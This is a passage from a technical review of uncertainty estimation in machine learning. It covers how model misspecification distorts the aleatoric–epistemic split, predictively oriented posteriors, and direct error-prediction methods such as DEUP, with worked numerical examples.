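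The best reply is that people rarely use epistemic estimates as reports of belief. They use them to decide which cases to hand to a human or, as Kendall and Gal suggested after the 2016 crash, to warn that a car may have misread a scene. Both uses require a number that rises with error. The word "irreducible" can also mislead. Someone running the forecaster whose model class can't separate the two kinds of day would be right that more data won't help, but might wrongly conclude that nothing else could improve the forecasts. These are good objections to how people label and use existing estimates, but they have less force against the decision-theoretic framework, which holds the training method fixed and never equates irreducible uncertainty with noise.

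The two groups agree that the spread does not measure error, and Jiménez and colleagues cite Bickford Smith and colleagues in support. But Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the aleatoric–epistemic view, while Jiménez and colleagues would keep it and list the sources of epistemic uncertainty in more detail. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) quote Sale and colleagues (2026), who defend the distinction and blame its alleged failures on "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

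Alamri and colleagues themselves put the usual two terms and the systematic error into one equation. They draw outcomes from the models and score the true probabilities on them, which for log loss gives

total = KL(average prediction, truth) + mutual information + average of the members' entropies

The last two terms are the usual epistemic and aleatoric estimates. The KL term, which they call "grounding", measures how far the model is from reality, and in general nobody can compute it without knowing the truth. If ten models all give a 50% chance of rain when the true chance is 90%, the grounding term is 0.74 bits, the epistemic estimate (mutual information) is zero and the aleatoric estimate (average entropy) is one bit. The grounding term differs from the 0.53 bits of bias calculated earlier because the KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction. If the true chance were 50%, the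 grounding term would be zero, but the epistemic and aleatoric estimates would stay the same.

This treats systematic error as separate from both kinds of uncertainty. But systematic error still distorts the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, as Jiménez and colleagues describe. In the 90% case, for example, the average entropy overstates the noise.

### What more data could remove

Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Approximation error is not epistemic under this definition, because it remains however much data the user collects.

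Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, follow this reasoning to its conclusion in a supplement to their work on reinforcement learning. They study agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent stores its past moves and trains on them again, a technique called experience replay, and it needs a rule for choosing which moves to replay. The standard rule favours moves whose results the agent predicted badly, which wastes effort on moves with random results. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues replaced it with a score that rises with the epistemic estimate and falls with the aleatoric one:

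score = ½ log(1 + epistemic estimate / aleatoric estimate)

When an agent learns by replaying stored moves, an error is worth replaying only if further training can remove it. Suppose the epistemic estimate for each move is η + C, where η is the reducible part and C is a fixed amount caused by misspecification. If the agent replays moves in proportion to this total, C makes their shares more equal. Two moves with η of 4 and 1 should get 80% and 20% of the replays. If C is 10, they get 56% and 44%, and as C grows, the shares approach 50% each. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues conclude that a fully reducible measure would have to subtract C, although they admit that C is hard to measure.

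Their main method instead uses the ensemble's disagreement plus the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the value it is learning to predict. They include this distance because the members can agree and still be wrong. In the extreme case, networks that start from identical weights don't disagree at all, however large their error.

They acknowledge that the added distance could reflect two kinds of error. If the members drift together during training, further training can remove the error, so the distance should raise the score. If the model class is too limited, the error will never go away, and the score should leave the distance out. They could not tell in advance which effect would be larger, but after testing their method on 57 Atari games, they suggested that it was the drifting together.

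The Atari results are weak evidence for that. The new method had a higher median score than the standard ones and beat ensembles with the same architecture and other replay rules. But none of those rules used disagreement without the added distance, so the comparison does not show what the distance contributed. A smaller experiment did isolate its effect, using an agent that learned the average payouts of five slot machines. Adding the distance generally gave more accurate estimates than disagreement alone. However, this agent kept a separate estimate for each machine and could represent every average exactly, so there was no approximation error to subtract.

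Jiménez and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty more broadly, so that it also includes uncertainty that a better model would remove. An agent that can't change its own architecture has little use for this definition, but the engineer who builds the agent may need it.

Defining "epistemic" narrowly as "removable by more data" also excludes less systematic error than it appears to, because much estimation bias shrinks as data accumulates. In the earlier example, the penalty halved the estimate of θ, which gave a squared bias of 2.25 when θ was 3. With nine times as much data and the same penalty, the estimate shrinks by only a tenth, and the squared bias falls to 0.09. A measure of spread that omits this bias is therefore incomplete even under the narrow definition.

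Defining the term this way has a further problem. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that uncertainty about a network's weights can remain even with unlimited data that identify the right function, because a large network can express the same function in many ways. For positive x, a hidden unit with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3 contributes 6x. Two units with both of those weights divided by √2 contribute 3x each, so the total is the same. The sum of the squared weights is also the same, so weight decay does not favour either version. The posterior stays spread over all such versions, although their predictions agree exactly.

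Anyone who equates epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty about the weights, as Kendall and Gal do, therefore has to accept that more data will not remove all of it. The remaining uncertainty is harmless to a user who cares only about predictions, but it means that "uncertainty about the weights" and "whatever more data would remove" are different definitions, even without considering systematic error.

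### A model class rich enough to contain the truth

If the model class contains the truth, approximation error is zero and nobody needs to decide where it belongs. Kato and colleagues distinguish three views of the matter:

- The class is large enough to contain the truth. Epistemic uncertainty is then the distance between the trained model and the one that unlimited data would produce.
- The class does not contain the truth, but researchers ignore this and measure the same distance.
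- The class does not contain the truth, and epistemic uncertainty also includes the distance from the best model in the class to the truth.

Kato and colleagues think that most practitioners assume the model class contains the truth, that it rarely does, and that researchers therefore mostly ignore real misspecification. They point out that researchers who define epistemic uncertainty differently can't directly compare how well their methods estimate it.

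The usual defence of the assumption is a universal approximation theorem. In its standard form, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs and any tolerance above zero, there is a network with one hidden layer that stays within that tolerance of the function over the whole range. For this reason, Jiménez and colleagues accept that approximation error vanishes for many types of deep network.

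The theorem is narrower than this use suggests. As Kato and colleagues point out, the network may be impractically large, and training may not find it. The theorem also applies only within the chosen range of inputs, so it does not help with extrapolation.

It also concerns the function a network computes, not the shape of the noise around that function. Kato and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes Gaussian noise when the true noise has heavy tails, meaning extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian. Even with unlimited data, the model never matches the true distribution.

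Suppose the noise follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a network has learned its mean and variance perfectly. About one outcome in 160 then lies more than four standard deviations from the mean, roughly 100 times the one in 16,000 that the network's Gaussian implies. Every retrained network would make the same mistake, so the epistemic estimate would be zero. The aleatoric estimate would be correct, because it is only a variance.

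A more flexible output distribution would fix this particular error. But Kato and colleagues explain that a good model is harder to find in a larger class, so variance tends to rise as misspecification falls. Switching to a different class can even increase misspecification if the new class does not contain the old one. They suggest using nested classes, each containing the one before, and choosing the size that best balances variance and misspecification. They leave open whether anyone can estimate both in practice.

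Jiménez and colleagues can reply that regularisation creates estimation bias even if the approximation error is exactly zero. To justify ignoring systematic error, defenders of the split therefore need evidence that training leaves little bias, as well as a rich model class.

### Trusting a calibrated spread

Hoarau's epistemic calibration requires the mean prediction to match the observed frequency among inputs with the same second-order distribution. Hoarau proves that this holds exactly when the variance equals the members' average squared gap from that frequency, which is the condition mentioned earlier.

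The second version sounds like a test of the spread, but the proof shows that it isn't one. Let r be the observed frequency, φ the prediction of a randomly drawn member and m the mean of those predictions. Then

average of (r − φ)² = (r − m)² + variance of φ

If the left side has to equal the variance, the variance cancels and only r = m remains. The condition therefore holds for any variance as long as the mean is right.

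In the earlier example, ten models that forecast 50% every day passed with a spread of zero, although every forecast was off by 0.4. Suppose instead that each day half of the models forecast 10% and the other half forecast 90%. The mean is still 50%, so these models also pass, but their spread is 0.16. In both cases the squared error of the mean forecast is 0.16 every day. The spread, which is the epistemic estimate, equals that error in the second case and is zero in the first, yet both sets of models get a perfect score.

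Hoarau defines the expected epistemic calibration error to measure how far a model departs from the condition. The calculation groups test inputs with similar member predictions into bins. For each bin, it takes the average squared gap between the members' predictions and the observed frequency, then subtracts the average reported variance. The score is the average absolute value of these differences, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin. When the bins are narrow, the variance cancels here as well, leaving roughly the average squared gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency. Forecasts that were off by 10 percentage points in every bin would score only 0.01.

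Hoarau first tested the measure on a toy problem with two overlapping clouds of points, where the true probabilities are known. Bayesian logistic regression, whose assumptions suit this problem, was almost perfectly calibrated. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did worst among the methods the theory covers, but their error fell from 0.07 with ten training points to 0.007 with more than fifty. A deep ensemble scored well overall, although its spread peaked in slightly different places from its error.

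The harder test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Hoarau compressed the images with another network and trained each method on ten tasks, each of which was to pick out one class. DropConnect, a relative of dropout that switches off random weights instead of units, had an error of 0.00 on every task, to two decimal places. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles never exceeded 0.01, and random forests scored 0.03 or 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression scored 0.00 on nine tasks and 0.24 on the truck task.

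Hoarau takes such results as a sign that epistemic calibration is a natural property of many models. The low scores suggest that the mean forecasts are good, but they are not evidence that the spread follows the error, because models with the same mean forecasts and no spread would have scored about as well.

The condition requires more than ordinary calibration. Suppose a set of models has a mean forecast of 50% every day. The models agree on half of the days, and it rains on 40% of those. They disagree on the other half, and it rains on 60% of those. The forecasts are right on average, but the models fail the condition because their spread helps to predict rain, which Hoarau's theorem rules out for a model that meets the condition.

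Hoarau infers that the spread of such a model cannot encode bias. That is too strong if bias means the gap at each individual input, as it does for Jiménez and colleagues. For example, suppose that on some days every model says 50% and the true chance of rain is 50%. On other days, half the models say 10% and half say 90%, and the true chance is 10% or 90%, equally often. It rains on half the days of each kind, so the models pass and the spread is useless for predicting rain. But the spread is zero on the days when the mean forecast is exactly right, and 0.16 on the days when its squared error is 0.16. A model can pass whether its spread tracks the error perfectly or ignores it, so a user can't tell from a pass which kind of spread their model has.

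## The case for replacing the Bayesian posterior

One family of remedies changes the rule that produces a model's spread, because Bayes' rule can give misleading uncertainty estimates when every candidate model is wrong. An exact posterior with the right prior accounts, on average, for the bias its own regularisation creates, assuming one of the candidates is true. If none is, the posterior still narrows as data accumulates and eventually concentrates on a wrong model.

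### Certainty about the least wrong candidate

Suppose an analyst fits a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1 to 10,000 data points. The data come from an equal mix of two normals centred at −3 and +3, each with variance 1. The true mean is 0 and the true variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the variance within each normal and 9 from the squared distance between each centre and 0. No value of θ gives the right distribution, because the model has only one peak.

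Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every data point, so the log posterior adds up the log-likelihoods. In this model, the average log-likelihood is, apart from a constant, minus half the average squared distance between the data and θ. This average is −5 when θ is 0, −5.005 when θ is 0.1 and −9.5 when θ is 3. A centre of 3 fits half of the data very well but the other half so badly that 0 fits better overall, even though only about 2% of the data lie within 1 of 0.

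The log-likelihood gap between 0 and 0.1 is only 0.005 per data point. Over 10,000 points it adds up to 50, so with a nearly flat prior the posterior density at 0 is about e⁵⁰ times the density at 0.1. The posterior's standard deviation is 1/√n, or 0.01. More data would narrow the posterior further, but it would still concentrate around the same wrong model.

The posterior concentrates on the parameter value with the lowest expected log loss, and therefore the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that the posterior also concentrates near values that minimise this divergence in much larger model classes, under conditions on the prior and the size of the class. Approximating the posterior does not avoid the problem. In *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, Wang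 and Blei proved that posteriors from variational Bayes, the family of approximations that includes Bayes by Backprop, centre on the same value.

### Intervals of the wrong width

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out how wide the posterior becomes. For a smooth model with one parameter, it approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate. Its variance, and the variance that the estimate would really show across fresh datasets, are

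posterior variance = 1 / (nV)

sampling variance = S / (nV²)

V is the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence at its minimum, and S is the variance, across data points, of the slope of the log-likelihood at that same point. If the model is correct, S equals V, so the two variances agree, and with plenty of data a Bayesian 95% interval contains the true parameter about 95% of the time. The two variances can differ if the model is wrong.

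In the example, V is 1 and S is 10. The posterior standard deviation is therefore 0.01, while the estimate's standard deviation across datasets is about 0.032. The nominal 95% interval extends 0.0196 on either side of the estimate and contains the best-fitting mean, 0, only about 46% of the time.

The interval can also be too wide. If the data came from a single normal with a variance of 0.25, it would be twice as wide as necessary and would contain the best-fitting mean 99.99% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart give this example in general form and note that coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) also finds that intervals can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the true distribution.

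The width of this interval hardly affects prediction. Correcting it would raise the predictive variance from 1.0001 to 1.001, when the true variance is 10. The usual formula gives an aleatoric estimate of 1 and an epistemic estimate of 0.0001, so neither includes the other 9 units of variance. The excess risk, measured by log loss, is about 5.5 bits per data point, and more data would not reduce it.

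Much of the excess risk comes from fixing the variance at 1. A model that learned its variance, as a network with a variance head does, would estimate it as 10, and the excess risk would drop to about 0.7 bits. Its prediction would still peak at 0, where there are hardly any data. Examples like this are therefore partly an argument against assuming a known noise level, an assumption most users of variance heads don't make.

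The 2012 theorem also assumes a single best-fitting parameter value, which large networks lack, as Rügamer's example showed. These networks' predictions can still all converge on the same wrong function, which leaves the epistemic estimate near zero.

### Scoring the averaged prediction

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, keep the model and the prior but change what the posterior optimises. Their starting point is that Bayes' rule solves a minimisation problem. Among all distributions Q over θ, the Bayesian posterior is the one that minimises

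average over the data of [average over Q of −log p(x|θ)] + KL(Q, prior) / n

The first term is the average loss of the individual candidates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and it fades as n grows. Without the penalty, the best choice of Q would put all its weight on the candidate with the lowest loss, so nothing in the data term rewards keeping a range of candidates. The predictively oriented posterior minimises

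average over the data of [−log (average over Q of p(x|θ))] + KL(Q, prior) / n

The only change is that the averaging over Q now comes before the logarithm. The loss applies to the averaged prediction, which is the one that people will use. For a data point at exactly 3 in the two-centre example, the losses in bits are:

| Weights | Average of the candidates' losses | Loss of the averaged prediction |
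|---|---|---|
| All on 0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Half on −3, half on +3 | 14.3 | 2.3 |

A data point at −3 gives the same figures. Averaging the candidates' losses favours the single centre at 0, because each outer candidate fits half of the data very badly. Scoring the candidates' average prediction favours the split between the outer candidates, because one good candidate is enough to give each data point a reasonable probability.

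The general version allows any proper scoring rule in place of log loss, and a learning rate λ that sets how much the data count against the prior. For log loss, the solution satisfies

weight of θ ∝ prior(θ) × exp[(λ/n) × sum over the data of p(x|θ) / P(x)]

where P is the averaged prediction. A candidate gains most by predicting the data points to which P gives little probability. If nearly all the weight were around −3, P would be tiny for the points around +3, and any candidate that predicted those points would gain enormously.

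McLatchie and colleagues prove results for three situations, assuming independent data and some regularity conditions. If the model class contains the true distribution, the new posterior's predictions are worse than those of a Bayesian-style posterior by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as log n/√n, where n is the number of observations. If some mixture of candidates predicts better than any single candidate, the new posterior predicts strictly better on average than the Bayesian-style one once n is large enough, and its predictions approach those of the best mixture. In the third situation, which they call convex recovery, some mixture equals the true distribution, as in the two-centre example. The new posterior's predictions then converge to the true distribution, and its prediction intervals become calibrated.

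When the model is right, this protection comes with a slower guaranteed rate of convergence. In a standard parametric model, the proofs guarantee that the posterior converges to the true parameter at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with the usual n^(−1/2). For 10,000 data points, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. McLatchie and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the learning rate in their proofs, which grows only as √n, and not to the averaging.

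### Earlier versions and their results

*Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) starts from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the log loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the individual predictions. Masegosa narrows the gap between the two by adding a variance term to the Bayesian objective. In *PACᵐ-Bayes*, Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020) draw m candidates from the approximate posterior and take the logarithm of their average likelihood, which they describe as a one-line change to existing code.

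Their simplest test resembles the two-centre example. They fitted a normal distribution with a variance of 1 to five data points from an uneven mixture of two normals. The Bayesian prediction diverged from the truth by 9.6 bits, and with unlimited data it would have diverged by 10.0 bits. The prediction from their own objective diverged by 0.38 bits.

They then trained a small Bayesian network, with three layers and 40 hidden units, on 10,000 points from each of three regression problems in which the assumed noise was wrong. The figures are divergences from the true distribution, so lower is better.

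| What the model got wrong | Standard variational Bayes | Masegosa's objective | Morningstar and colleagues' objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed too little noise | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Assumed constant noise when it varied | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Assumed one peak when there were two | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

These improvements are large, but the standard method was at a severe disadvantage because its noise variance was fixed. The network had no output for the noise level, so the new objective could match the noise only by making networks with different weights produce different predictions.

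McLatchie and colleagues object that both earlier methods approximate the posterior with a convenient family of distributions, such as independent normals over the weights. If the best posterior is not in that family, more data will not remove the resulting error.

They tested their own version on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, using a 21-parameter regression to predict each one's redshift from its colours and brightness. Redshifts have a long upper tail that the model's normal noise cannot match. In cross-validation, the Bayesian intervals were systematically too narrow at nominal levels above 90%, while the new posterior's coverage was much closer to nominal and its predictions had a lower log loss.

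### Scattering neutrons from calcium

In *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a nuclear reaction. The data come from a 1964 experiment that fired neutrons at calcium-40 and recorded how they scattered at different angles. An exact calculation would have to track 41 interacting particles, so physicists use an "optical potential", a simplified model of the force between the neutron and the nucleus. The one used here had seven parameters and is known to be only an approximation.

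The Bayesian posterior's 68% interval covered only half of the observations. Using a loss less sensitive to outliers, while still averaging it over candidates, also gave overconfident predictions, because the errors were systematic and did not come from a few extreme points. McLatchie and colleagues call the new posterior's uncertainty "substantially more faithful" and show that its predictions are wider, but they give no coverage figure for it, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

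They also compare the two posteriors on a parameter that describes how sharply the edge of the nucleus falls off. Older estimates usually lie between 0.6 and 0.8 femtometres, and the new posterior agrees with this range much better than the Bayesian one, which puts substantial weight below it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prior was already centred on a standard published estimate. A posterior that stayed closer to the prior would also have agreed better with the literature.

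Physicists can also keep Bayes' rule and add the missing error to the model. *Bayesian calibration of a regional optical potential* (2026) infers the size of the model error along with the physical parameters, and checks how often its intervals cover the measurements. It also uses a power posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power to adjust the weight of the data. In the two-centre example, a power of 0.1 would widen the posterior standard deviation to the correct 0.032, and an explicit error term could supply the missing 9 units of predictive variance. The prediction would still have one peak if that term were normal, but the analyst would see the 9 units separately from the rest of the variance.

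### A repaired prediction and a misleading split

The new posterior puts about half its weight near −3 and half near +3, so its averaged prediction is almost exactly the true distribution. But applying the formula that splits the variance causes a problem, because each candidate has a variance of 1 and the candidates' means lie 3 from their average.

| | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate | Total | Excess risk in bits |
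|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 | 5.5 |
| Predictively oriented posterior | 1 | 9 | 10 | about 0 |
| Correct values for the true distribution | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The prediction is right and all 10 units of uncertainty come from randomness in the outcome, yet the formula labels 9 of them epistemic. The Bayesian estimate had the opposite problem, because it was close to zero when the prediction was badly wrong. An operator who used the new estimate to send uncertain cases to a human would send every case, although no human could predict them better. Someone who used it to decide where to collect data would keep collecting it here, although more data would not improve the prediction.

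McLatchie and colleagues wouldn't accept that the 9 is simply a mistake. They describe the remaining spread as "irreducible uncertainty due to model misspecification", and it does show that no single θ explains the data. After 10,000 observations, an analyst should notice a standard deviation of 3 in θ, which is 300 times the Bayesian figure. It is a warning about the form of the model, but it does not measure how far the prediction is from the truth.

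The label also depends on how the analyst describes the same prediction. With log loss and a fixed number of candidates, the new method is closely related to fitting a mixture model with equally weighted components. Someone who fitted a two-component mixture to this data would get the same two centres and the same forecast, but would treat the choice between the centres as part of the outcome's randomness and so label all 10 units aleatoric.

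One of McLatchie and colleagues' own experiments has the same feature. They divided a square into quadrants, labeled every point in one quadrant 0 and every point in the opposite quadrant 1, and labeled points in the other two by fair coin tosses. No single straight boundary describes this pattern, but an equal mix of a vertical and a horizontal boundary does, and the new posterior found such a mix from 1,000 points. In the coin-toss quadrants, half of the candidate boundaries predict 0 and half predict 1. As their predictions approach certainty, the epistemic estimate approaches one bit and the aleatoric estimate approaches zero, even though the labels in these quadrants are pure noise.

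In other cases the spread comes from an error that a better model would remove. The 2026 paper simulates an epidemic in which the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, drops from 2.5 to 2.0 after a public health intervention, but the model holds it constant. The Bayesian posterior concentrates on a single compromise value, while the new posterior produces a less confident prediction. Adding a change point to the model would fix this, so that part of the uncertainty can reasonably be called epistemic. Both hidden structure and plain randomness make the new posterior spread its weight, so the spread alone does not show which one caused it. The ambiguity disappears if the analyst knows that the data contain no noise, and misspecification-aware regression for atomic simulation uses this knowledge.

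The new objective has a further problem with yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a model gives the same chance of rain every day, with a uniform prior on that chance, and it rains on exactly 5,000 of 10,000 days. The averaged prediction depends only on the average of the candidates' forecasts, which is already 50% under the prior. Leaving the posterior equal to the prior therefore minimises both terms of the objective. The new posterior still spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 100%, while the Bayesian posterior has a standard deviation of half a percentage point.

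The resulting epistemic estimate is 0.28 bits whether the true chance is 50% every day, in which case the forecast is perfect, or alternates between 90% and 10%, in which case the excess risk is 0.53 bits. The convergence theorems about predictions still hold, because the 50% forecast is the best this model can make. The separate theorem about the posterior itself assumes that distributions over θ with nearly the same predictions are nearly the same distribution, which is false here.

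Having inputs helps somewhat, because candidates must then predict well at many inputs at once. McLatchie and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 5,988 golf putts to predict success from distance. The new posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they suggest might reflect two groups of golfers. But the data show only how often putts succeed at each distance, so one group whose success rate does not follow a logistic curve could produce the same pattern as two groups whose rates do. The two explanations would divide the uncertainty differently between epistemic and aleatoric.

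The method also does not indicate when mixing does not help. If the true distribution in the two-centre example were a single normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25, mixing several means could only widen a prediction that was already too wide. The new posterior would collapse onto 0, as the Bayesian one does, and its predictive variance would be 1, four times the correct value.

### Updating, computing and large networks

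Under Bayes' rule, each data point multiplies the posterior by its own likelihood, so an analyst can use today's posterior as tomorrow's prior and get the same answer as from analysing all the data together. The replacement loses this convenient property because the influence of a data point depends on how well the rest of the posterior already predicts it. A new observation changes the averaged prediction, and with it the influence of every earlier observation. McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that no simple rule computes the new posterior from the old one and the new observation alone, so a system that learns continuously would have to keep its old data or accept an approximation.

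The posterior is also slow to compute. The 2025 paper's method moves a set of interacting candidates, known as particles, until they settle, and the paper calls naive versions "infeasible for high-dimensional problems". The 2026 paper shows that standard sampling algorithms work if the number of particles is fixed. On crime statistics from 85 regions of France in the 1830s, drawing 4,000 samples with 256 particles took about four hours with one standard algorithm and about two minutes with a new one designed for log loss. With only 16 particles, sampling took about as long as ordinary Bayesian sampling and gave significantly better predictions.

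That model had nine parameters. The theory behind the faster methods suggests that the number of particles should grow as the square root of the number of data points, to about 100 for 10,000 points and about 1,000 for a million. When the model is a network, each particle is a complete copy of it. Learning the noise level can also cause problems. The 2026 paper constructs a model with an unknown variance for which the log-loss objective has no minimum, because the variance of a small share of the candidates can shrink towards zero around a single observation. A minimum still exists if the number of particles is fixed.

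The evidence on networks comes mostly from the earlier methods. Morningstar and colleagues trained Bayesian networks to fill in the bottom half of small images, and their objective beat standard variational Bayes. The benefit levelled off or reversed when they used too many draws per step, possibly because the gradients became too noisy. The objective also improved convolutional networks that classified small images. All these networks were small by current standards, and the two McLatchie papers demonstrate their more exact methods only on models with at most a few dozen parameters. If users of a large network mainly want to know how wrong a given prediction is likely to be, training a second model to predict the error avoids changing the posterior.

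## The case for measuring prediction error directly

When the members of an ensemble all predict about 10 and the true mean is 12, their disagreement doesn't reveal the error, but a few held-out measurements near 12 would. The second family of remedies uses such observed errors. Its supporters define epistemic uncertainty as the part of the expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid, and they train a second model to estimate it. A more radical option is to stop separating noise from ignorance and seek only a guarantee on the total error.

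### Excess risk as the definition

A predictor's risk at an input is its expected loss there. The Bayes predictor, which uses the true probabilities, has the lowest possible risk at each input, and that minimum measures the noise. Another predictor's excess risk is its risk minus this minimum.

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, argued that epistemic uncertainty should mean this excess risk, because it includes misspecification as well as the effect of limited data. For squared loss, a prediction ŷ has a risk of σ² + (ŷ − f)², where f is the true mean and σ² the noise variance. The Bayes predictor's risk is σ², so the excess risk is (ŷ − f)², which is 4 in the example. For log loss, the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier derivation, which was 0.53 bits for a 50% forecast when the true chance of rain was 90%.

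*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) extended this to every strictly proper scoring rule. Each rule has its own Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between the true and predicted probabilities, and the excess risk equals this divergence. Under the Brier score, for example, the excess risk is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities, so the same rain forecast has an excess risk of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

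Excess risk belongs to one trained predictor. Averaged over repeated training, it equals the squared bias plus the variance for squared loss, but a single value of 4 could come from an error that every retrained network would repeat or from an unlucky random seed. Lahlou and colleagues count the bias as epistemic partly because new data can reduce it. A network that has smoothed over a sharp feature may fit it after training on more examples from that region. (Approximation error would remain, which is why people who define "epistemic" as "removable by more data" reject the definition.)

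Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) object in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that excess risk can be small by luck. If an ensemble predicts 10 far from any data and the true mean happens to be 10, the excess risk is zero, although nobody could have known the prediction was right. They would instead average the excess risk over all the functions that remain plausible given the data. If the plausible true means at that input have an average of 11 and a variance of 4, the result is 4 + (10 − 11)² = 5, whatever the true mean actually is.

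That describes a learner's position better, but computing it requires the right prior, which is rarely available outside simulations. The two definitions also differ less in practice than in theory, because a model trained on observed errors can learn only the average error over similar inputs, which mixes lucky predictions with unlucky ones.

### Putting the posterior in place of the truth

The formula for excess risk contains the true probabilities, which are unknown. The usual Bayesian approach replaces them with draws from the posterior. Kotelevskii and Panov work out the possible substitutions, and the two weather services illustrate the results for log loss. In one, half the models forecast 10% and half forecast 90%.

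- Treating each model in turn as the truth and scoring the average forecast against it gives 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information.
- Treating the average forecast as the truth and scoring each model against it gives 0.74 bits.
- Scoring every model against every other gives 1.27 bits.
- Using the average forecast in both places gives zero.

In the other service, all ten models forecast 50%, and every one of these substitutions gives zero, even if the true chance is 90%.

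Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022) proved the general version in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference*. Excess risk calculated as if the model were correct equals the mutual information for log loss and the variance of the members' means for squared loss. They also proved that, if the model can represent the true mean, this variance is a lower bound on the average excess risk of the individual members. In the ensemble example, that average is 4.02, with 4.00 from the averaged prediction and 0.02 from the variance. The bound holds, but the variance is about 200 times smaller than the average excess risk, which is too small to be a useful warning. The bound also does not apply to the averaged prediction, which can be exactly right while the members disagree.

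*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, November 2026) again defines epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, this time mainly for language models, and again estimates it with mutual information. A better definition does not help much if the estimate still comes from disagreement among the candidates in the posterior. The estimate has to use observed outcomes to detect an error that all the candidates share.

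### Training a second model on the first one's mistakes

Lahlou and colleagues called their method Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, or DEUP. With a fixed training set, it works as follows:

1. Train the main predictor, keeping some labelled data aside.
2. Record the main predictor's loss on each held-out point.
3. Train a second model, the error predictor e(x), to predict these losses, using squared loss.
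4. Subtract an estimate of the noise, a(x), to get the epistemic estimate, u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

Squared loss for the error predictor e(x) is lowest when e(x) equals the main predictor's average loss at x, which is its risk there. In the example, e(x) would be 4.25, and subtracting the noise variance of 0.25 would leave the correct excess risk of 4. This can work even where errors of alternating sign cancel in the main network's training, because their squares do not cancel.

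Lahlou and colleagues suggest three ways to get a(x). If the outcomes contain no noise, as in many computer simulations, a(x) is zero. If the outcome can be measured several times at the same input, the sample variance estimates the noise there, and a model can learn how the noise varies between inputs. For example, with two measurements, 11.6 and 12.4, the estimate is half their squared difference, or 0.32. If the outcomes are noisy and repeated measurements aren't possible, the user sets a(x) to zero and treats the whole predicted error as a pessimistic estimate of the epistemic part. This is enough to rank inputs if the noise is about the same everywhere.

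The noise estimate has to come from a source that does not depend on how well the main network fits, which rules out the network's own variance head as a fourth option. Where the ensemble underfits, its variance heads learn the noise plus the squared error, 4.27 in the example. Subtracting that from 4.25 gives −0.02, which again misses the bias.

Even with such a source, the difference can be negative because both terms are estimates. Lahlou and colleagues saw negative values in a simulation with noisy data and recommended clipping them. *When Alpha Breaks* (2026) adapts DEUP to ranking stocks by predicting how far each stock will end up from its predicted rank, and it replaces negative differences with zero.

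Before DEUP, Yoo and Kweon proposed a network module in 2019 that predicts the main network's loss, but Lahlou and colleagues point out that it learns from errors on the training data. Those errors are usually smaller than errors on new data, especially when the network has fitted every training point. Jordahn and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing the mean and fitting the variance on separate data. Their method is in effect an error predictor that, unlike DEUP, doesn't subtract an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

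### Keeping a record of mistakes

Lahlou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that fits a curve and estimates a standard deviation at every input. They fitted one to noiseless points from 0 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2. In the gap between these ranges, the true curve went well outside the model's uncertainty band. They then added five more points and fitted a second Gaussian process, whose standard deviation was almost zero everywhere. This second fit used the new points but not the first fit's large errors on them. DEUP used those errors to learn how the first fit's variance related to its squared error, and gave much larger estimates in the gap.

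Measuring prediction error directly suits active learning, where new labels keep arriving. Each new label is used first to test the current predictor and then to train it, so the method needs no permanent held-out set. But the predictor's error at an input may be large before that input joins the training set and small afterward, so an error predictor that receives only the input has to learn a target that changes during training.

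Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor features that relate the input to the current training set: how densely the data cover that region, how much the predictions of a Gaussian process or ensemble vary there, and whether the input is already in the training set. The input itself is optional, and including it sometimes made results worse. To get the first errors to learn from, they split the initial data, train the main model on one part and record its errors on the other. They estimate that training takes about as much compute in total as training an ensemble of five networks.

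### Early experiments

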